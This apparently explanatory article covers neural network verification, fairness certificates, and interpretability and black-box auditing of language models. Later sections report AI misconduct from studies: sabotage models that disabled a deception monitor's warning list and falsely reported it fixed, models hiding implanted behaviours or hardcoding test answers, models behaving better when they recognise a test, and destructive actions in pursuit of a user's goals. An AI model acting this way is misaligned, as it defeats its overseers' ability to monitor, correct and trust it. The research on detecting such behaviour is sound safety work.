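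### Exact methods, bounding methods and the cost of certainty

Exact methods extend the splitting idea. Every ReLU unit is either on (its input is positive) or off. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum, whose maximum is easy to find. But the number of on-off patterns can double with each added unit, so a network with 300 units can have up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$.

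Bounding methods avoid this by passing ranges through the network layer by layer, as the first method did. They are fast, but the ranges get looser with every layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that they "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", though it adds that they work well in practice.

A better bounding method replaces each unit by a straight line above it. If a unit's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

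$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, the first unit's input lies between $-1$ and 2, and the second's between $-1$ and 1. Adding the two lines gives

$$f \le \tfrac{2}{3}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 - x_1 + 1) = \frac{5x_1 - x_2 + 7}{6}$$

This is at most 2, so the method gets the exact answer without splitting. It works because $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay in the formula, so both units must use the same values. This rarely happens in deeper networks, so a common approach is to compute such bounds first and, where they are too loose, split the problem into cases and bound each case again.

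As far as anyone knows, no method is fast on every network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, even for networks with one layer and simple requirements, finding a counterexample belongs to a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but, most computer scientists believe, impossible to find quickly in every case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, like the example above. Practical networks often store their numbers at reduced precision, and *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that exact verification is then harder still. These results describe the worst case, so they can't be used to predict how long a particular network will take to verify.

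### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best available answer comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen verifiers run on standard hardware with a time limit for each task. α,β-CROWN won the main track, settling 3,164 of 3,373 tasks with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting, as the best tools generally do.

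The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 of its tasks, which ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel slightly. However, the number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The competition also included two vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic architecture as large language models. They had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, because the people who proposed them had deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The winner proved 123 of their 200 tasks within 100 seconds each. The proposers had removed the easiest tasks, so the rate on ordinary images would be higher. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the proposers had also removed most tasks with counterexamples, so a tool that reported false proofs would rarely be caught on this set, and the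 organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other tasks as incorrect.

Most of the image tasks concern tiny changes to one photograph at a time, and even then some cases remain unproved. One network, trained to make proofs easier, classified 84% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the network would still be correct after changes of up to 2 brightness levels in 255. For about 7%, it found no answer in 1,000 seconds.

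Verification can prove more when a network has few inputs and each has a clear meaning. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that use five numbers describing the situation to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its requirements cover whole ranges of situations. Some of the verification tasks originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks, with a time limit of about two minutes per task. They proved that the requirement held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

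Requirements about text are harder to state, so one set of tasks used paraphrases to define them. The tasks tested a filter meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, or asks for medical advice. The proposers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn each one into a point described by 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those points. The filter had to give the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner settled all 1,080 tasks, 418 of them with proofs. But a proof applies only to paraphrases inside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces. The verified network also has only about 4,000 weights, and the proof does not cover the language model that supplies the numbers.

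Finally, verifiers have bugs, like other software. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers marked as incorrect, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, while computers round them when running the network, so answers very close to a limit can change. They would eventually like to require every tool to output a proof that can be checked independently.

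### Proving that a model treats similar people alike

The same methods can prove a kind of fairness. *CertiFair* (2022) calls a model globally individually fair if it puts every pair of similar inputs in the same class:

$$\text{for all similar } x, x':\quad D(x) = D(x')$$

If "similar" means identical except for sex, this requirement extends the inspector's paired test from ten thousand pairs to every possible pair. Verification suits it better than the parity gap, because the gap depends on who applies, which the weights don't show, and a proof about all possible pairs doesn't require that information. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) describes individual fairness as a worst-case measure covering every possible individual, whereas group criteria are statistics. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) lists as an advantage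 that its proofs require neither training nor test data.

*Fairify* (2022) introduced a method that divides the possible inputs into regions, prunes the network separately for each region, and has a logic solver look for an unfair pair in what is left. Each region ends with a certificate or a counterexample. A made-up credit model shows why regions help. Let $y$ be income and $d$ debts, both scaled from 0 to 1, and let $s$ be 1 for men and 0 for women. The lender approves anyone whose score is at least 0.5, where

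$$\text{score} = \text{ReLU}(y - d) + \text{ReLU}(0.2\,s - y)$$

The model never decides differently because of sex, even though sex enters the calculation. For incomes of 0.2 or more, the second unit is always off, so the verifier can delete it, which removes sex from the calculation. For incomes below 0.2, each unit is at most 0.2, so the score is below the 0.5 cutoff and the model refuses men and women alike. If the lender lowered the cutoff to 0.1, the same check would find a counterexample. With an income of 0.05 and no debts, a man would be approved with a score of 0.2 and a woman refused with a score of 0.05.

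*Fairify* tested the method on 25 real-world networks from four sources and reports that it outperformed a baseline. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) used it on networks designed to be fair before training begins, and the verifier certified them on every dataset, over the entire input space. This guarantee covers the networks before training, so it holds for the finished classifiers only if training preserves it. *FairProof* (2024) instead certifies fairness around individual applicants, without revealing the weights.

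A certificate of this kind guarantees fairness only under its definition of "similar". A model that refuses everyone from certain postcodes would pass a test comparing applicants who differ only in sex, even if most people living there are women. The verifier would detect the problem if "similar" also covered applicants who differ only in postcode, but someone has to include that in the definition before running the test.

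### How understanding can shorten a proof

The verifiers above need only access to a network's weights, so they work even when nobody understands the network. α,β-CROWN proved its 18 claims about a network with 138 million weights, which is more than anyone can follow. People who argue that opacity blocks verification tend to confuse access to the weights with understanding them.

Understanding how a model works may still affect how much computation a proof takes. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a trained network's weights what algorithm it runs, in terms people can follow. The team trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them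 all, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average.

Trying every input proves how accurate a model is and needs only black-box access, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model. The question was whether knowing how the models work would make it possible to prove, with fewer operations, that accuracy is at least some stated figure.

The team found that the models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. When a number goes up by one, the attention it gets rises by a factor of about 3.4, so the largest number usually wins. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The team turned different amounts of this understanding into 102 proof strategies, including these:

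| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| "Cubic" | The model's division into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| "Sub-cubic", plain | The full account of attending and copying | 2 million | 34.9% |
| "Sub-cubic", refined | The same, plus which quantities barely vary | 2 million | 70.2% |

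The cubic proof saves work by checking only simple inputs. To cover the input 5, 12, 60, 7, it checks mixtures of 60 and 7 with copies of either 5 or 12, but never both. If the model answers all of these correctly, its mathematical form guarantees that it also answers the original correctly. The sub-cubic proofs save more work by treating all numbers well below the largest as a group, which works because the models give those numbers so little attention.

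The proof assumes that anything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most. A wrong explanation can therefore produce a weak guarantee, such as the plain version's 34.9%, but not a false one. The refined version fixes a mistake much like the one in the two-unit example, where a proof adds up worst cases that can't happen together. It bounds the sum more tightly by using what was learned from studying the models about which quantities barely change. This doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

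Understanding the model made much shorter proofs possible, but these gave weaker guarantees, and only a better understanding recovered some of the lost strength. Gross and colleagues also compared models at a fixed proof length. The guarantee tended to be tighter when a simplified picture of the attention mechanism fitted a model's weights more closely. In the clearest case, the closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between models. This is the most direct evidence that explaining a model helps to verify it, though it comes from a toy task small enough to verify by brute force.

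A proof can also test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guarantee. A better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used this approach to compare explanations of networks trained on algebra problems. Its new explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations, which the paper argues had not fully accounted for the models' behaviour.

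Such proofs are difficult to scale up. Even in a one-layer network, Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors in several parts could, in the worst case, combine into an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors don't add up in practice. The proofs are also hard to write, and earlier work wrote them by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck for larger models and looks for ways to derive the proofs from a second network trained to pick out the model's internal features.

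One way around the worst-case problem is to give up on strict proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes estimating a network's behaviour from its weights by reasoning that is usually right but not guaranteed. The hope is that this will work even where no short human explanation exists. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this approach can beat sampling at estimating an average output. So far that result holds only for networks with random weights, not for the trained networks that people deploy.

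### Large models and requirements without a definition

Verification has so far reached only small language models, and with qualifications. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million weights in its smallest version. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify that GPT-2's choice of the next word fragment stays the same under tiny changes to the input's numerical form. At the largest radius of change, 0.002, it succeeded for 20 of 50 samples. These certificates are not strict proofs, since they include a safety margin that the developers increased after an attack overturned two earlier certificates. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a component that closes quotation marks in a model of GPT-2's size, but the researchers had built and inserted that component themselves. The model's own mechanism for the task was still there, and they measured it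 without verifying it. Today's leading language models are far larger than GPT-2, and people use them for a much wider range of tasks.

Some faults may stay hidden whatever the model's size. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain planted flaws, even with access to the weights.

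A faster verifier also wouldn't help with requirements that nobody can specify precisely. The theorems of Gross and colleagues can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, and "the model does not deceive its users" has none. To check it, a verifier would need a rule that classifies every possible output as deceptive or honest. But the same sentence can be a lie in one conversation and a joke in another, depending on what the user already believes and, arguably, on what the model represents as true. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability tools don't directly address this specification problem either.

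The pedestrian detector has a milder version of the same problem. No formula describes "every image that shows a pedestrian", so its requirement used small changes to a photograph that a person had already labelled. The manufacturer could prove that requirement for a million photographs and still not know whether the detector recognises someone in a costume that appears in none of them.

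## Does looking inside help auditors of large language models?

When no proof is possible, an auditor with white-box access can still look for evidence in a language model's activations. Researchers have tried this for both fairness and safety. Some also tested the same models from the outside, so the internal evidence can be compared with the results of those tests.

### Probes, features and steering

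A language model splits a text into word fragments and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every fragment is represented by a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

A probe is a small program that detects a concept in a model's activations. To build one for sex, an auditor runs the model on applications from men and from women and averages the activations in each group. Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and the average is (1, 4) for men and (5, 4) for women. The averages differ only in the first number, so the direction for sex runs along it. If a new application has activation (4.5, 2), its first number is closer to the women's average of 5 than to the men's average of 1, so the probe predicts that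 the applicant is a woman.

An accurate probe shows that the model contains the information, but the model may not use it. In the made-up credit model that *Fairify*'s method would certify, sex entered the calculation without ever changing a decision.

Probes require the auditor to know what she is looking for. If she doesn't, she can break the activations down into features, which are directions that each stand for one recognisable concept. Single neurons rarely do. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), explains that models mix many concepts in the same neurons, which lets them represent more concepts than they have neurons. Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. The usual tool for separating the concepts is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of directions $f_i$ from a long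 list:

$$h \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_m f_m$$

where nearly all of the amounts $a_i$ are zero for any given text. Another AI model then helps to label the directions. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

Steering means changing the activations while the model runs. The simplest way is to add a multiple of a direction $v$:

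$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in this way, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. An auditor can also clamp a direction, which fixes every activation at the same value $b$ along it. If $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u - b)\,u$$

In the example with two numbers, $b$ could be 3, halfway between the men's and women's averages. The activation (4.5, 2) then becomes (3, 2). Every applicant now has the same value along the direction for sex, and the second number is unchanged. If steering a direction changes the model's decision, the model uses whatever information that direction encodes. The auditor still has to show that the direction encodes only sex.

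### An internal test for bias

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used steering to run a kind of paired test inside the model. They had language models decide whether to convict a defendant, whether a loan applicant is a bad credit risk, whether to admit a student, and which answer to a medical exam question is right. For each model, they used separate texts to find a direction for gender and one for race. They then removed explicit mentions of gender or race from the cases, moved the activations step by step from one end of each direction to the other, and recorded how the decisions changed. The bias score is the slope of a line through the results.

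As a baseline, they ran a black-box test that changed the input instead, for example by stating that the applicant was female. The sizes of the two scores are only roughly comparable, because the black-box score is a difference between two groups and the steering score is a slope.

On the admissions and medical tasks, both methods found little bias in most models, which suggests that steering doesn't always produce a finding of bias. The methods disagreed on the credit task. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, stating the applicant's sex changed the rate of "bad credit" answers by less than one percentage point, while steering gave a score of about 5 points in women's favour.

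To find out whether real inputs could produce the same effect, Cyberey and colleagues ran another black-box test. They did not mention the applicants' sex, but gave them first names that almost only women or almost only men have. The table shows the scores on the credit task. Negative scores mean fewer "bad credit" answers for women.

| Model | Black-box, sex stated | Black-box, first names | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction |
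|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

So the bias in Llama-3.1-8B was real, and an auditor without access to the internals could have found it by thinking to test names. But she would have needed to choose the most one-sided names, because the score fell to −1.3 once the test included slightly less one-sided ones. Steering didn't require anyone to guess which words the model associates with gender.

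The measures differed most for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts. The only evidence in each criminal case was something the defendant had said, either in African American Language or in White Mainstream English. Changing the dialect moved the conviction rate by 2.9 points, and steering for race gave a score of 19.7. But a second race direction, taken from other texts and a different layer, gave only 4.6. When Cyberey and colleagues stated the speaker's race outright, the conviction rate for black defendants was 14.7 points *lower*. None of these numbers should be taken as the model's racial bias.

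Steering seems to isolate the concept fairly well. Cyberey and colleagues measured the share of variation in credit decisions explained by each of the other fields, such as credit history. Steering for gender changed those shares by at most 0.01, while adding first names changed them by up to 0.07. But the size of a steering score depends on how the auditor scales the direction. The method also assumes that a concept lies along a single straight line, which isn't true of every concept.

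### Finding hiring bias from outside and removing it from inside

More realistic prompts can also expose a bias that simple tests miss. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the interview rates were nearly equal. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of black candidates. Three leading commercial models of the time showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

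Across the study, the gaps reached about 12 points and always favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. They were hard to predict. In the commercial models, the racial gap disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before deciding, then returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks found all this without looking inside the models. They then used the internals to remove the bias, by clamping the race and gender directions at their midpoints in four open models. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and typically below 1, but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. They had taken the directions from made-up decision scenarios, so the fix worked on résumés even though it wasn't fitted to them. They checked the fix with a black-box test, running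 the paired résumés again.

The fix also provided some evidence about why the models favoured candidates with links to historically black colleges, even when the résumés were otherwise anonymous. Clamping the race direction removed most of the gap, so the models were probably responding to race rather than to the colleges' prestige or location. An auditor couldn't have established this from the outputs alone, just as an auditor couldn't use outputs to tell the credit model that refused poor people from the one that refused certain postcodes.

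### Searching for an unknown behaviour

Karvonen and Marks knew they were looking for racial and gender bias, but a safety auditor may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated auditor performs without this knowledge. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely discloses when asked. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

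The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool or set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged that any guess described the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each target 16 times in every configuration.

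With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which was black-box, it succeeded in 58.0%. A helper model wrote many varied snippets of plain text, the target continued them outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. In one, the target wrote the user's next message, and in the other, it continued an answer that someone else had started. None of the three did better than chat when the agent had to write the snippets and openings itself.

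The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoder features, a method that reads an early guess at the next word from a middle layer, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Whether the tools helped depended on how the target model had acquired its behaviour and how hard it was to get the model to disclose it.

| The target learned its behaviour from | Resistance to disclosure | Success with internal tools, compared with chat alone |
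|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Weaker | 6.7 points higher |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Example conversations | Weaker | About the same |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

These are averages over the five tools. The black-box tools also did badly on the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger resistance. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on those targets.

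Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance led it to ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the best black-box tools.

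### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. One tool let the agent have the target continue plain text that the agent wrote itself, and in two thirds of the runs the agent never used it.

A tool can also waste the agent's time. Steering towards honesty made targets admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

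Even relevant evidence may not lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One target wrote code that merely returned the answers expected by the tests when it was given an impossible programming problem. One of the features was for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. It also misread evidence from black-box tools, so better access to the internals alone would not solve this problem.

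A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve. Their main results also come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Because a run succeeds if any of the ten guesses is right, the success rate doesn't measure how many wrong guesses a developer would have to check.

Another limitation is that the tests use implanted behaviours. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that are fairly easy to read. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find, so the tests probably overstate how well the internal tools work. On the other hand, several of these tools use only activations from 50 generic prompts, which may not trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

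Other experiments were more favourable to internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In another they cite, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training, and inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. That method needs a copy of the model from before the training, which the developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

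### Catching saboteurs by their behaviour

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help build new ones, so a model that tried to sabotage the company would have many opportunities. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit would detect such a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and made two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent called Petri put each model through about 2,100 staged conversations and tasks, then wrote a report. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, based on their behaviour and written reasoning.

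He identified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Some of the evidence was blatant. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI models for signs of deception, it emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

Without Bowman, the audit would have missed two of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged sabotage in nearly all the relevant transcripts, but those flags disappeared when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report and average scores. The averages for two saboteurs looked normal because the harmless models also misbehaved erratically, and more often than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues note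 that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models.

The test shows that behavioural auditing can catch a saboteur that doesn't try to hide, which is much easier than catching one that does. In one staged task, a saboteur refused an employee's unauthorised request to release another AI model. In its written reasoning, it referred to a hidden goal of sabotage and considered whether the situation was a test, in which case refusing might earn it trust. Bowman could read that reasoning, but without it he would have seen only a correct refusal.

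### When a model recognises a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It weakens behavioural evidence because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in testing than it is in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. In 2,100 staged situations, an auditor would expect about 2 incidents instead of 21. Running more tests of the same kind would only make her more confident in a rate that is a tenth of the real one.

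Models' outputs are a poor guide to how often they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on six models with a probe built from ordinary user conversations and standard test questions. On all six, the probe's AUC for telling the two apart peaked above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of the models' answers contained no sign that the model was treating the prompt as a test. Steering along the probe's direction made the models mention being evaluated more often, so the direction affects what they write.

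That doesn't prove the models had silently concluded that they were being tested. A maths exercise differs from a casual chat in many ways, and the probe may partly detect those differences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that much of what looks like awareness in models' answers is a response to the prompt's format. One model, Gemma-2 9B, distinguished tests from real use with 57.5% accuracy, which fell to 33.8% when the researchers reworded the prompts. A probe on its activations still separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98, so the information was still inside the model even though its answers no longer reflected it.

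Developers can use a model's internals to measure how often it represents its situation as a test. They can also suppress that representation by steering and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the developer's published report on the new model's abilities and safety tests, has sections on both.

In Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, using steering to suppress awareness of being tested led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The blog thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, so suppressing that reasoning would remove a safeguard that also works in real use. Steering reduced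 the model's written mentions of being tested more than its unwritten awareness, so the model may still have recognised some of the tests.

Internal analysis of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) suggested that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test, according to hugobowne's summary (*Section 4a*). A summary by harshitrathod (2026) adds that Anthropic judged this rate low enough, together with other evidence, to keep its confidence in the audit. If the model never misbehaved in those 29% and recognised tests at random, the true rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.4 times the measured one. It would be higher still if the model mainly recognised the tests that gave it the best opportunities to misbehave, or if the internal tools missed some cases where it suspected a test.

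Anthropic also used features during training. hugobowne describes in *Section 4b* how an automated process sampled transcripts and looked for features linked to deception, evaluation awareness and cheating on tasks.

The problem persists in later models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that rates of evaluation awareness are "significant, and not always verbalized", as they were for Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. An auditor who saw only the actions couldn't tell whether they were mistakes.

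People also disagree about how well Anthropic measures evaluation awareness. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found more written evaluation awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while the data from Petri suggested the opposite. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that the system card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also argues that the AI evaluators used come largely from the same family as the model, so they may share its blind spots.

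### The dispute over relying on interpretability

Amodei argues that developers need interpretability because a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence about deception. He compares questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach you something but can't settle the matter. He wants a test like an MRI scan that is highly likely to find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, although Amodei himself bet strongly on five to ten years.

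The research on evaluation awareness supports Amodei's premise, since probes detect a distinction that the models rarely mention in their answers. The steering audit of Llama-3.1-8B also fits, because it flagged a dependence on gender that the first black-box test had almost entirely missed. But the AuditBench results are discouraging for the 2027 goal, because internal tools on average lowered the agent's success rate on the targets that best resisted disclosure, and Amodei's argument is mostly about models like those.

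Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, objects that this argument holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to accept the argument. He agrees that a sufficiently sophisticated model could fake good behaviour. But the tools for reading internals also make errors, and he doubts that they can prove a model isn't deceptive, since an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.

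This objection applies to Casper and colleagues' chatbot auditor, who found no trace of users' politics in the activations, because a different classifier might have found one. One reader replied to Nanda that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another answered that, as far as he knew, existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that they covered.

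Nanda also thinks black-box methods have more potential than Amodei's argument implies. An auditor can ask many copies of a model the same question and look for contradictions, or edit the model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it isn't being tested. The saboteur test, the realistic hiring prompts and AuditBench's best tools all support his view. But another reader pointed out that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model's answers sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. Answers may therefore be less trustworthy in practice than in experiments, which would make internals more useful by comparison.

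Nanda wants to keep using interpretability, although he expects no method to be highly reliable for AI far more capable than people. He values internal evidence because it tends to fail in different cases from behavioural evidence. In December 2025, he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models and turned to methods it could test on concrete tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

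## Are explanations of a model's decisions good evidence?

An auditor can ask for explanations of a model's decisions instead of studying its internals. Explanations usually take fewer resources and are closer to what an applicant wants. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice listing the "principal reasons". The law requires those reasons to match the actual basis of the decision, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Researchers have proposed using explanation methods to write these notices when the model is opaque. The accuracy of the notices would then depend on how faithfully the methods describe the basis of the model's decisions.

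### How LIME and Shapley values work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the method that makes altered copies of an application and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. Let $f(z)$ be the model's answer to a copy $z$ with fields $z_1, \dots, z_d$. LIME looks for the weights $w_0, \dots, w_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w_0 - w_1 z_1 - \dots - w_d z_d\bigr)^2$$

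where $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original application. It usually keeps only a few fields, so that people can read the result. All of this needs only black-box access.

The explanation depends on which copies LIME makes. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least 30,000 a year and has lived at the same address for at least two years. An applicant earns 29,000 and has been at her address for three years. If LIME varies her income by up to 2,000 and her time at the address by up to six months, only income changes the decision, so income gets all the weight. If it instead varies her time at the address by up to three years, some of the copies fall below the two-year limit, and time at the address gets some weight too. Both explanations accurately describe the copies they were fitted to.

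Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on games with many players, and they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the players are the fields, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. The method starts with no information about the applicant and reveals her fields one at a time. Each field gets credit for how much the expected output changes when it appears. That change can depend on which fields came earlier, so the method averages over every possible order. For field $i$ out of $d$ fields, this gives

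$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all fields, $S$ is a set of fields already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only those are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the fields in $S$ come before $i$. Twenty fields have about a million subsets, so the popular software package SHAP often estimates the values instead of computing them exactly.

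The formula leaves open what the model should receive in place of the fields that nobody has revealed yet. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this often the most consequential choice in the whole method. The interventional version takes the missing fields from other people at random:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional version averages over real people who share the revealed values:

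$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The interventional version breaks any correlation between the revealed fields and the rest, so it can query the model about people who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at one address for 30 years. The conditional version avoids this but requires estimating how every set of fields relates to the others. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

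### A model that ignores group membership

Suppose a model approves everyone in postcode A and refuses everyone else. If 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 live in postcode A, the parity gap is 50 points. When the groups are the same size, the model approves 55% of people overall. The application form asks for group membership, but the model doesn't use it.

With two fields there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of group membership is

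$$\phi_{\text{group}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{group}) - v(\text{nothing})\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{postcode})\bigr]$$

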